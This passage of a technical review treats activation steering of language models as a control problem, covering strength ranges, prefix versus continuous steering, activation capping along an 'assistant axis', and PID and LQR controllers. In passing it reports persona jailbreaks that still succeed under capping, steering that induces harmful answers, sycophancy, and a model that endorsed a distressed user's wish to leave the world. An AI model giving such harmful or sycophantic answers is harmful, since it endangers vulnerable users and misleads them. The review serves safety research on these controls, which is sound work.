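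Yap describes the response to the tool-use vector as a phase transition. At multipliers 1 and 2, more scenarios ended without any tool call. At 3, the model searched the web compulsively, and searches made up 88% of its calls. But the average number of calls more than doubled at each step, so the evidence for a jump comes from the share of scenarios without calls. That share rose from 38% to 58%, a difference of ten scenarios. The final behavior is clearly different, but Yap tested no multipliers between 2 and 3, so the data do not show how abruptly it changed.

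The other two vectors, for persistence and risk-taking, only suppressed behavior. The model asked for help less but did not consistently act instead. Under a linear rule based on the number of questions, this would count as progress toward autonomy.

The size of the push did not determine when the model collapsed. At multiplier 3, only the deference vector stopped all tool calls, although it was smaller than the tool-use vector (10.2 versus 12.8 times the root-mean-square size of the model's activations). This root-mean-square size is probably the typical size of a single entry in an activation. Since an activation in this model has 2,048 entries, the tool-use push would then be about 28% of the activation's length.

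### Sycophancy and random vectors

Steering strongly in any direction may change a model's answers, so the effect of a steering vector has to be compared with that of random vectors of the same length. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They asked Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B philosophical questions after stating the user's opinion, and measured the log-odds of the answer that matched that opinion. They steered with a vector built for sycophancy and with vectors for roles such as a skeptic or a judge, all scaled to length 1, and used ten random vectors as controls.

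| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths tested | up to ±5,000 | up to ±500 |
| Log-odds of agreeing, unsteered | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Change with the sycophancy vector | −0.88 at −2,000 | −1.97 at −200 |
| Change with random vectors, same strength | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Change with the skeptic vector | −0.71 at +2,000 | −1.82 at +200 |
| Change with random vectors, same strength | −0.15 | −0.76 |

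Per unit of strength, the sycophancy vector changed Qwen's log-odds about 22 times as much as Gemma's. Kelkar and colleagues say the range of useful strengths differs between the models because Qwen's activation vectors are shorter, but they set each range by watching for degradation, not by measuring those lengths.

On Gemma, random vectors had little effect, so most of the reduction came from the chosen direction. On Qwen, random vectors produced more than half of the sycophancy vector's average reduction, and their effects varied widely. Without this control, the gain estimated for the direction would include changes that almost any disturbance could cause.

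Similar changes in log-odds also produced different changes in behavior. On Qwen, the skeptic vector lowered the log-odds by 1.82 and the share of sycophantic answers by 18.1 percentage points, while the judge vector lowered the log-odds by 1.70 and the share by only 4.4 points. An answer changes only when its log-odds cross zero, so the drop in sycophantic answers depends on how the shift is spread across questions.

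On both models, the average for the three critical roles improved as positive strength increased up to the chosen value, but the full curves did not always move in one direction. At ±500, some vectors broke Qwen, and one made it repeat "the truth that is the truth" over and over. A broken model that chooses between two answers at random agrees with the user about half the time. Unsteered Qwen agreed 84% of the time, so a complete collapse could look like a large reduction in sycophancy.

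### The usable range

Steering has to be strong enough to change the behavior but weak enough to leave the text intact. The linear rule gives a minimum strength of r/g, where r is the required shift in log-odds and g is the gain per unit of strength. If damage to the text grows as cα², where α is the strength, and an engineer will accept damage of at most C, the maximum strength is √(C/c). Suppose the required shift is 2, the gain is 0.5, the damage is 0.01α² and the engineer will accept damage of at most 0.1. The minimum strength is then 4 and the maximum is 3.2, so no strength works. Steering at a layer with a gain of 0.75 and the same damage would lower the minimum to 2.7, which is below the maximum. Weaker steering over more tokens might also help.

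Some measured ranges of useful steering strength are very narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful answers at 16 layers at once, using 313 prompts. At strength 1, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one was harmful. At strength 3, only 63 were coherent, and at strength 5, only four were. Any useful strength for this vector must lie in a small interval, which a coarse search could miss.

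The range also differs between prompts and may be empty for some. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), normal strengths did not work on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference for these prompts, but the responses often became incoherent or went off topic. The form of the controller matters too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering each activation to a target projection degraded less at high strengths than adding a fixed vector did.

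*How Far Can You Steer?* provides the most systematic measurements of the upper limit. Deepanshu Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, for a total of 56 cases. In each case, Raj looked for strengths that kept the drop in score on each of three knowledge and reasoning tests within a set limit, chose the one with the largest effect on multiple-choice answers, and tested it on new questions. "Passed" in the table means that the effect remained and all three drops stayed within the limit.

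| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The effects on behavior carried over well to new questions, where steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 across all the selected strengths, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. Most failures at the 1-point limit came from the accuracy tests, although statistical uncertainty accounts for some. Each loss had to stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of its confidence interval, which is hard to show for a one-point limit with about 1,500 questions.

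A strength that passes these tests can still harm other abilities. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by an average of 10 percentage points, though with only 64 problems, most of the individual losses were within the margin of error. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average. Relative dose, the length of the push relative to the activation, was a fairly good guide to the loss in prediction quality (rank correlation 0.82), even though it does not determine the effect on behavior.

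Raj also applied these strengths to open-ended questions, with 24 prompts for each of three behaviors, and had a language model score the responses from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average score was 1.35 with steering away from the behavior, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. For hallucination, both directions raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Steering away from refusal lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering toward refusal also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. A strength that works on multiple-choice answers may therefore not increase refusals in generated responses, so an engineer who wants a model to refuse more often has to choose the strength using generated responses.

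## How long to steer: continuous input or a brief push

Most of the strengths in the previous section came from steering every generated token. Linear control theory predicts that the effect of steering fades once the input stops, so an engineer would have to keep steering to the end of the response. But if activation basins persist from one token to the next, a brief push at the start may be enough.

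### The cost of holding a linear system in place

Let x(t) be the projection of token t's activation onto the steering direction, measured from its unsteered average. In the simplest linear model, a fixed share a of this value (the persistence) carries over to the next token, and steering adds u:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u

To stay at a target x\*, the input has to replace what the system loses at each step. Setting x(t) and x(t+1) both equal to x\* gives the holding cost,

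u = (1 − a)x\*

Holding the state at a target x\* for T tokens takes a control energy of T(1 − a)²x\*², where a is the persistence. For a target of 1 and a response of 300 tokens, a persistence of 0.5 requires an input of 0.5 per token and a total energy of 75. A persistence of 0.95 requires only 0.05 per token and a total energy of 0.75.

When the input stops, the effect shrinks by the factor a at every token. At a persistence of 0.95, a single push at the start would have to be about 4.6 million units long to keep x above 1 for all 300 tokens. In a linear system, the effect of one push can last through a long response only if persistence is very close to 1. At 0.999, 74% of a push remains after 300 tokens. But steering at every token would then build up to about 259 times the effect of a single push, so a strength that works for one push would be far too strong if applied at every token.

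Steady input also takes less energy than occasional pushes. At a persistence of 0.95, an engineer who steers only every tenth token needs pushes of 0.64 to keep x from dropping below 1. This takes about 16 times as much energy as steering every token by 0.05.

### A system with two basins

The prediction changes completely if the system has a second basin. Consider the map

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(x(t) − x(t)³) + u

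Suppose a model's state is a number, where −1 means complying with a harmful request and +1 means refusing it. Without input, a state at −1 or +1 stays there, while a state a little below 0 drifts to −1 and one a little above 0 drifts to +1. The model starts at −1.

The map has a slope of 0.8 at −1, so its linearization at that point behaves like the earlier system with a persistence of 0.8. The target is 2 units away, so in the linearization, holding the state there takes an input of (1 − 0.8) × 2, or 0.4, at every step. In the true map, a single push of just over 1 moves the state from −1 past the edge at 0. The map then carries it to +1 and keeps it there without further input.

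| Input | Energy over 300 steps | Final state predicted by the linearization | Actual final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 at every step | 48 | +1 | +1.8 |
| One push of 1.1 | 1.21 | −1 | +1 |
| Five pushes of 0.243 | 0.30 | −1 | +1 |

The linearization, which doesn't represent the other basin, predicts all three final states incorrectly. An engineer who trusted it would steer at every step, use about 40 times as much energy as the single push, and overshoot the target.

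Five weaker pushes cross the edge with a quarter of the energy of one strong push, so the shortest intervention does not use the least energy. A push that barely crosses the edge also takes longer to work. After a push of 1.1, the state takes about 30 steps to pass 0.9, and a model could write several harmful sentences in 30 tokens. A push of 2 moves the state to +1 at once but uses an energy of 4. Later disturbances, such as new user messages, can also push the state back across the edge.

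Finlayson and colleagues made Llama 3 refuse a harmless question by steering one token. Their experiment resembles this map, but a general test requires many prompts and a comparison with full steering.

### Prefix Steering

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, October 2026) compares continuous steering with a brief push. Its method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few. The paper tests prefixes of one and five tokens on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

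Three of the five tasks were responding safely to harmful requests from HarmBench, writing with positive sentiment and writing politely. In the other two, the model solved math problems and had to give its final answer inside a LaTeX box for one task and in plain text for the other. For the first three tasks, Zhu and Zhu measured the damage to general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the formatting tasks, they measured how many math answers were correct. They repeated the tests with COAST, a method that rotates each activation to a set angle from the steering direction without changing the activation's length.

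On OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of full steering's safety on HarmBench and preserved more accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Steering more tokens made the model only modestly safer and lowered its accuracy further. Across the four models and five tasks, steering a prefix of one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's effect with a smaller loss of accuracy, although full steering had a stronger effect in some cases. Steering five tokens generally controlled behavior better than steering one, but it lowered accuracy more.

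Zhu and Zhu also tried reducing the steering strength linearly or exponentially, and tested two methods that adjust it at each token. Several of these had stronger effects than a short prefix, but none consistently improved both behavior and accuracy.

The method for choosing strengths may have put full steering at a disadvantage. The strength for each duration was the one that had the largest effect on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. The only options were 1%, 10%, 100% and 1,000% of the typical activation length. A push of 100% at every token would probably ruin the text, so full steering may have been limited to 10% when 20% or 30% would have worked better. A push at a single token can be much larger without ruining the text, so the wide gaps between options matter less for a prefix.

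Steering only a short prefix doesn't always take less control energy, which is the sum of the squared steering lengths over all steered tokens. If the typical activation length counts as 1, steering 128 tokens at 10% of that length takes an energy of 1.28. Steering one token takes an energy of 1 at 100% and 100 at 1,000%.

In these experiments, the evidence that the effect on safety persists comes from single responses of at most 512 tokens. The formatting tasks allowed up to 4,096 tokens, and the prefix still affected how the model presented its answer after a long stretch of reasoning. A linear system with a persistence of 0.95 would have lost practically all of the effect by then.

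### Trading steered tokens for strength

Zhu and Zhu also worked out how strong a push at one token must be to replace weaker pushes at several. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called values, that it computes from the activations of the available tokens. Adding λr at several tokens, where r is the steering direction and λ the strength, shifts this average in proportion to λ times the total attention weight on those tokens. Adding βr at a single token j shifts it in proportion to β times the weight on j. The two shifts are equal when

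β = λ × (total attention weight on the steered tokens) / (attention weight on token j)

If k tokens receive equal attention, β is kλ. If two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, and the engineer steers only the first, β is 4λ.

The match is approximate because a push also changes how much attention a token receives. The lemma's bound on the error is proportional to the change in attention score that r causes, so the match is exact if r doesn't change the scores. The bound also contains the square of β, so it allows much larger errors for strong pushes. To test the lemma, Zhu and Zhu compared steering 128 tokens at 10% with steering one token at a range of strengths, using 100 HarmBench examples on OLMo 3 7B. The predicted β gave the smallest average difference in attention output of the strengths they tried.

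Replacing k equal pushes with a single push k times as strong takes k times as much energy, because steering k tokens at λ takes kλ², while steering one token at kλ takes k²λ². To imitate 128 equally weighted pushes, each 10% of the activation length, a single push would have to be 12.8 times that length. Prefix Steering can therefore save energy only if a push too small to imitate full steering is still enough to change the course of the response. Zhu and Zhu also warn that matching the attention output does not identify the best strength for behavior, and that a perfect imitation of full steering might reproduce its damage too.

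The lemma covers one attention head at one layer while the model processes one later token. Attention weights change from token to token, so no single β can match full steering for the whole response.

Another set of experiments suggests that which tokens are steered matters more than how many. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the maximum steering strengths used in four settings. The maximum was 50 for a Gemma model and 80 for a Llama model, both when steering only the last prompt token and when steering every output token. For both models, it dropped to 5 when steering every prompt token and to 3 when steering the prompt and output together. Steering the whole prompt may be more harmful because it obscures what the user asked.

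### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for the lasting effect, and their experiments do not distinguish between them. Steering may change an internal state that continues to influence later tokens, or it may change the first few words, which then act as context for the rest of the response. In a transformer, an internal state that lasts from one token to the next has to be in the cached keys and values, because each new token's residual stream starts afresh.

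An edit to the key-value cache can keep affecting a model's output without further steering. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the cached keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and later tokens pick up the change through attention. The paper also argues that a single edit is more stable than activation steering, whose effects can build up across layers and tokens.

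Steering in Zhu and Zhu's formatting tasks may also depend on the cache. They built the steering vector from the difference between prompts with and without an instruction about the answer's format. Adding this vector at the last prompt token may store something like that instruction in the cache, where later tokens can attend to it. The reasoning before the answer need not mention the format, so the generated text less obviously carries the effect forward than it does in a refusal that opens with "Sorry".

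Other evidence suggests that the text a model has already written shapes what it does next. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward step-by-step reasoning on grade-school math problems. Without steering, the most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols, which begin a direct answer. Steering worked better the earlier it came, since it is mostly too late to start reasoning once the model has begun to write an answer. The effect of steering a single feature of the model's activations dropped sharply after the first generated token and soon approached zero, while the effect of steering ten features weakened more gradually.

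*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) has the most direct test of how much steering affects later tokens through the cache. Vitenko steered a reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to spend less time doubting its own work, by adding a vector as long as the activation itself at each paragraph break. Vitenko then ran 789 of the steered answers through the model twice, with and without the added vectors. Directly after a steered paragraph break, the probability of the next token differed between the two runs by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

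This is good evidence that the edits did not build up in the cache and distort ordinary text, but weaker evidence that the cache cannot sustain a behavior. The model expresses doubt, with words such as "Wait", mainly at the start of a paragraph, and in this test every paragraph began right after a steered token. Nobody measured whether earlier edits alone would have prevented doubt at the next paragraph break.

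Vitenko's method steers in repeated pulses instead of continuously, and the effect did not fade. In a separate test on 120 questions, 39% to 47% of paragraphs from the sixth to the fiftieth began with doubt without steering, and at most 0.5% did with it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Starting later made little difference. Answers were 49% shorter when steering began at the first paragraph break and 44% shorter when it began at token 1,024.

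Steering verb tense seems to work best just before the model produces the verb, according to *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025). Steering the prompt succeeded on only one of two tasks, and steering late or for too long caused topic changes and broken text. The study was small and qualitative, with two tenses and three examples per task.

These results suggest that a brief push works best for a choice the model makes once and then sticks to, such as whether to refuse. A choice that comes up again in every paragraph or sentence may need a new push each time. Keeping a model safe probably involves both kinds of choice, since a model that begins with a safe answer can still add a harmful detail later.

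An experiment with four conditions could test whether Prefix Steering works through the words the model has already written or through the edited cache entry for the steered prompt token. Researchers would stop a response after, say, 20 tokens and let the model continue from either the steered or the unsteered text, with either the edited or the original cache entry. A refusal after the steered text with the original entry would show that the words are enough, while a refusal after the unsteered text with the edited entry would show that the cache entry is enough.

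### Adding a vector and taking it away again

Persistence across layers looks quite different. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the push into some other lasting change, the effect should have survived the subtraction.

They used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating words from English to Spanish. They added each vector to prompts whose example answers were shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Seven vectors each in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had a clear effect. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless the subtraction came at a late layer. The earliest layer where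 subtraction left much of the effect was between 22 and 24 of 28 in Qwen and between 18 and 25 of 32 in Llama, depending on the vector.

Shih and colleagues found no evidence that an early push quickly becomes a self-sustaining task state. The residual stream seems to carry the vector forward, and the model depends on the vector until late in the forward pass.

But the test could miss a basin, because subtracting a vector is a push in the opposite direction. In the two-basin map, suppose a push of 1.1 has moved the state from −1 into the other basin, where it has settled at +1. If the input stops, the state stays at +1. Subtracting 1.1 instead moves it to −0.1, and it drifts back to −1. Since the two basins are the same width, any push large enough to cross in one direction is large enough to cross back. The result therefore rules out an early change that survives the subtraction, but not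 one that would last if nothing were subtracted.

Shih and colleagues also compared brief and continuous input across layers. They took the last-token activation from a prompt with correct examples and inserted it into the run with the shuffled prompt. When they did this at the chosen layer and every later one, each model preferred the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Inserting it at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2% of that gain. The later layers probably overwrote the change with information from the shuffled examples, which were still in the context.

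A single push could work, but only if it was very large. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the correct and shuffled activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At that size, they produced 54% of the gain from replacing the activation at every remaining layer in Qwen and 82% in Llama. When they were scaled down to the length of the typical difference, they produced only 0.7% and 1.7%. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

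In the same paper, a single edit had a lasting effect. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models to solve puzzles by writing down the current state after every move. They then edited the activation at one written state to encode a different state, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the model wrote the whole sequence itself, the change carried over to later states. In one version, the model followed the edited path in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states.

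Both explanations for Prefix Steering apply to this result. The text at the edited token still showed the old state, so the edit could only affect the next state through the model's activations. The model then wrote a state that followed from the edit, and after that the text could carry the change too.

Persistence across tokens and across layers can differ because the model samples a token only at the end of each forward pass. Suppose steering raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.4 to 0.6, and the model always picks its most likely token. This modest shift puts a whole word in the context, and the word stays there even if researchers remove the vector from later activations. If they instead subtract the vector at a later layer of the same pass, the model has not yet written anything. A model could therefore behave almost linearly across its layers and still have separate basins across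 a response.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

An engineer can steer some of the tokens throughout a response, instead of just one or all of them. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers each token with a fixed probability. *Right Token, Right Time* (November 2026) examines whether choosing the tokens deliberately works better than choosing them at random when the number of steered tokens is the same.

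It describes steering with the linear model from the start of this section, except that each push has a fixed size and is either on or off. If each push raises the next token's alignment by g, steering a share p of the tokens raises the long-run average by gp/(1 − a). The share needed to raise it by r is then

p = (1 − a)r / g

With a persistence of 0.8, a push of 0.4 and a target one unit above the unsteered average, the engineer has to steer half of the tokens. The push then averages 0.2 per token, the same as the constant push needed to hold the target when every token is steered.

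The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic text and toward fear or sadness. One method steers the tokens that are least aligned with the target behavior. The other, CLABS, also accounts for how far the last few tokens have fallen short. When the fewest tokens were steered, these methods changed behavior two to three times as much as steering random tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain. With about half of the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token on fear and sadness.

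The table shows how steering Gemma away from toxicity affected its answers to 200 ordinary instructions. The last column is the share of steered answers that GPT-5 mini preferred to the unsteered ones, with ties counting as half.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, least aligned | 24.5 | 57.1% |
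| Half, CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |

Answers were harder to keep helpful when steering toward fear. With half of the tokens steered, GPT-5 mini preferred the CLABS answers only 44.6% of the time, which was still better than 38.4% with full steering.

These results conflict with the linear model the paper uses to analyze its controller. In that model, every push has the same effect, so the choice of tokens should not change the average. The large advantage of deliberate selection means that some tokens respond more than others. Part of the advantage may come from the setup, which caps each activation's projection onto the steering direction at 40. In the runs that steered Gemma toward an emotion, each push was 30 units long, so a token already at 25 would gain only 15 units. Random selection loses more of its input to this cap.

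The comparison also lacks a baseline that steers every token at lower strength. In the linear model, steering every token at half strength has the same average effect as steering half of the tokens at full strength, and it uses half the energy. The paper uses the same strength for all methods, so it doesn't show whether weaker steering of every token would have preserved fluency just as well. It also doesn't test a short prefix, Zhu and Zhu did not test budgeted selection, and nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model.

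### Immediate switching and persistent escape

A change in behavior right after a push may disappear later. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how often this happens when the push is a piece of text. Kaplanski did not steer activations, so the doses don't apply to steering, but the ways of measuring persistence do.

Kaplanski had GPT-4o mini continue its own output for 30 steps and inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of text partway through. The inserted text looked like a natural continuation but led in a different direction. Kaplanski grouped similar passages into clusters and checked which cluster each run ended in. With about 40 inserted tokens, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from a matching run without the insertion.

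This figure greatly overstates the effect of the inserted text. Two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, because the model samples tokens at random. Even a 400-token insertion raised that rate by only about 32 percentage points.

A stricter measure, persistent escape, counts only runs that left their original cluster at the insertion and were still outside it at the end. When the model could see only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs escaped persistently with a 400-token insertion, and only about 16% were still in the cluster they had first moved to. The inserted text had usually dropped out of view by the end of these runs. When the model could see the full history, persistent escape passed 50% at about 400 inserted tokens and reached 75% to 80% by 1,500. It took about 1,500 tokens for half the runs to end in the cluster they had first moved to,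 though that estimate is imprecise.

Memory could matter in the same way for Prefix Steering. In a long conversation, software may drop the oldest tokens to save space, including the steered one. The effect would end at that point if it depends on the token's cache entry, but if it depends on the generated text, it could last as long as enough of that text remains.

A push that stops a model from giving harmful instructions moves it out of the original basin, but the model may then drift from refusing into some other unwanted behavior. A useful test of brief steering would therefore check the end of the response as well as its beginning, and would compare steered runs with repeated unsteered ones. Zhu and Zhu's experiments always picked the most likely next token, which removes random variation between runs. Many deployed models sample their tokens, so a push that holds in those experiments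 may hold less often in use.

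## Controllers that respond to the model's state

An engineer who steers at a fixed strength has to choose it for the tokens that need the most correction, and every other token gets the same push. A controller that measures each activation first can leave alone the ones that are already in the safe region. Activation capping is the simplest controller of this kind. It replaces an activation h with

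h + max(τ − v·h, 0) v

where v is a unit vector along the steering direction and τ is the lowest projection the engineer allows. With a threshold of 5, an activation that projects to 3 gets a push of 2, and one that projects to 7 gets nothing. Despite the name, capping used this way sets a floor.

Suppose that 30 of the 300 tokens in a response have a projection of 3 and the other 270 have a projection of 7. Capping with a floor of 5 pushes only the 30 low tokens, each by 2, and uses a control energy of 120 (30 × 2²). A fixed push of 2 at every token also raises the low ones to 5, but it uses 1,200 (300 × 2²) and moves the other 270 to 9, which may be outside the usable range. If a token later drops to 1, the fixed push raises it only to 3, while capping pushes it by 4 to reach 5.

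The saving depends on the threshold the engineer chooses. With a threshold of 8, every token in this response would be outside the region, and capping would take an energy of 1,020.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

To choose a threshold, an engineer has to know where a model's activations normally lie and what moves them. *The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, measured both in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and averaged the activations over each character's answers to the same 240 questions. The assistant axis points from the mean of these character averages to the mean activation of the model's default responses. A high projection onto the axis therefore means the model is close to its default assistant persona.

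Another model then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each lasting up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed within their usual range when they helped with code or writing. They drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although the simulated users were not trying to jailbreak them. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

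Technical questions and requests for a checklist or an edit kept the projection high. It fell when the user disclosed painful feelings, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed the model to describe its own experience. A linear regression on a numerical summary of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous turn.

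The user's message predicted the model's position better than it predicted the step from the previous position. This suggests that each message largely sets the position anew, so a correction in one turn may do little for the next. If positions mostly carried over and each message added only a small step, the message should predict the step better. The evidence is indirect, because the regression did not include the previous position and a user's message also reflects the conversation so far.

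The models could also recover without steering. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped at once. Later requests for ordinary explanations raised it back to the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but after this recovery it refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

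To test whether position predicts harm, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further the opening turn was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between openings. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, which makes a floor on the projection a reasonable safeguard. But many openings far from that end didn't lead to harmful answers either, and a floor would alter those too.

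### What capping achieved

The researchers tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of projections from the models' role-playing and default responses. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. Capping helped only when it was applied at several neighboring layers. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Both are later than the best layers in most of the sweeps described earlier.

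With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores stayed about the same on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised them slightly. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

Many jailbreaks still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still have the models giving harmful answers to 26% to 35% of the prompts.

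Capping ran at every token, including those in the prompt, so the controller read the activation each time, even when it added nothing. It may have added something quite often, because the paper reports that the average default response projects to about the 25th percentile, which is also where the threshold was set. If ordinary activations spread evenly around that average, about half of them would fall below the threshold and receive a push. The main results are rates of harm and benchmark scores, which do not show how much less capping added to the activations than steering at a fixed strength would have.

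The researchers also replayed several harmful conversations with capping on. In one, Llama without capping had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays used the original user messages, so the simulated user could not react to the better answers. None of the models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

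### The smallest correction into a safe set

Capping needs a direction and a threshold, and a classifier can supply both. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, trained a linear probe at each layer to estimate how toxic a text is from the activation of its last token. The probe computes a score w·x from the activation x and converts it to a probability. The engineer sets a maximum probability, and b is the score at that maximum. If w·x is above b, the smallest change that brings it down to b is

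θ = (b − w·x) w / ‖w‖²

If w·x is already at or below b, θ is zero. Capping uses the same rule, but with a lower limit instead of an upper one and a w of length 1.

Suppose w is (2, 1, 2), so ‖w‖² is 9, and an activation scores 3, which the probe maps to a 95% chance of toxicity. The engineer allows at most 12%, so the score must be no higher than about −2. Adding −5/9 times w, a correction of length 1.67, lowers the score to −2. An activation that scored −3 would not be changed, because it is already within the limit.

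After the correction, the probe's score at that layer is guaranteed to be within the limit for any prompt. Cheng and Amo Alonso confirmed this in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B for toxicity, sentiment and language, with allowed score ranges spread from near 0 to near 1.

The correction is the smallest possible at each layer, but the total over all layers may not be. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0 and must be at least 1 after the first layer and at least 4 after the second, and the second layer doubles its input. Correcting one layer at a time takes a push of 1 and then a push of 2, for an energy (the sum of the squared pushes) of 5. Choosing both pushes together would give 1.6 and then 0.8, for an energy of 3.2. Cheng and Amo Alonso first posed the problem across all layers, but solving it would have required computing gradients during every forward pass, so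 they used the layer-by-layer version, which adds almost no computing time.

### Adding up past errors

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is a standard method in industry, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to steering. If r(k) is the difference-in-means vector at layer k, which serves as the error, the steering vector is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

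The first term is proportional to the current error, the second to the sum of past errors, and the third to the latest change in the error. If the errors along one direction are 4, 2 and 1 at three successive layers, and the three gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the push at the third layer is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55.

The second term, which is based on the sum of past errors, removes an error that proportional steering leaves behind. Suppose each layer keeps 80% of the error left after steering and adds a disturbance of 0.6. With a proportional gain of 0.5, the error settles at 1, where the disturbance replaces what steering and the layer remove. The second term keeps growing while any error remains, until it contributes 0.75. The layer keeps 80% of that contribution, or 0.6, which cancels the disturbance. The second term can overshoot, which the third term dampens.

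Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average error stays bounded under PID steering if the gains meet certain conditions. They also prove that the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach, and that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot. One condition is that proportional steering alone must shrink every possible error at every layer. If some layer can triple an error, the proportional gain has to be between 2/3 and 4/3. A transformer may also have too few layers for the error to settle. The researchers illustrate the theory with an untrained 150-layer model and the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

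These guarantees apply to an average over training prompts. Because the method is open loop, it adds the same vector even when the activation is already safe.

In tests on 1,000 prompts, PID steering reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B. With only the proportional term, the rates were 0.68% and 1.21%. The differences between the two versions are about as large as the variation between runs, so the benefit of the integral and derivative terms is uncertain. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 points in Llama.

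### Activation-LQR

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) does the looking ahead that LiSeCo gives up. It replaces strict limits with a price on error and a price on input, and minimizes the total over all layers:

J = Σ [δ(k)ᵀQ(k)δ(k) + u(k)ᵀR(k)u(k)]

Here δ(k) is the deviation from the target at layer k, and u(k) is the input. The matrices Q(k) and R(k) set the penalties on deviation and input, and the last layer has only the deviation penalty. If an activation is 4 units short of its target and both weights are 1, the best single input is 2, which closes half of the gap. Reducing the input weight to 0.1 raises the best input to 3.6. If deviation is penalized only at the last layer, and very heavily, the solution approaches the least-energy input from the Gramian.

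Skifstad and colleagues published their version, Activation-LQR, in April 2026. They linearize each layer, then work backward from the last layer to find how expensive a deviation at each layer will become later. This gives a matrix K(k) for each layer, and the input is

u(k) = (β(k) − v(k)·z(k)) K(k)v(k)

where z(k) is the activation, v(k) is the unit steering direction, and β(k) is the target projection. The target is the distance between the two class means at that layer, multiplied by a number the engineer chooses.

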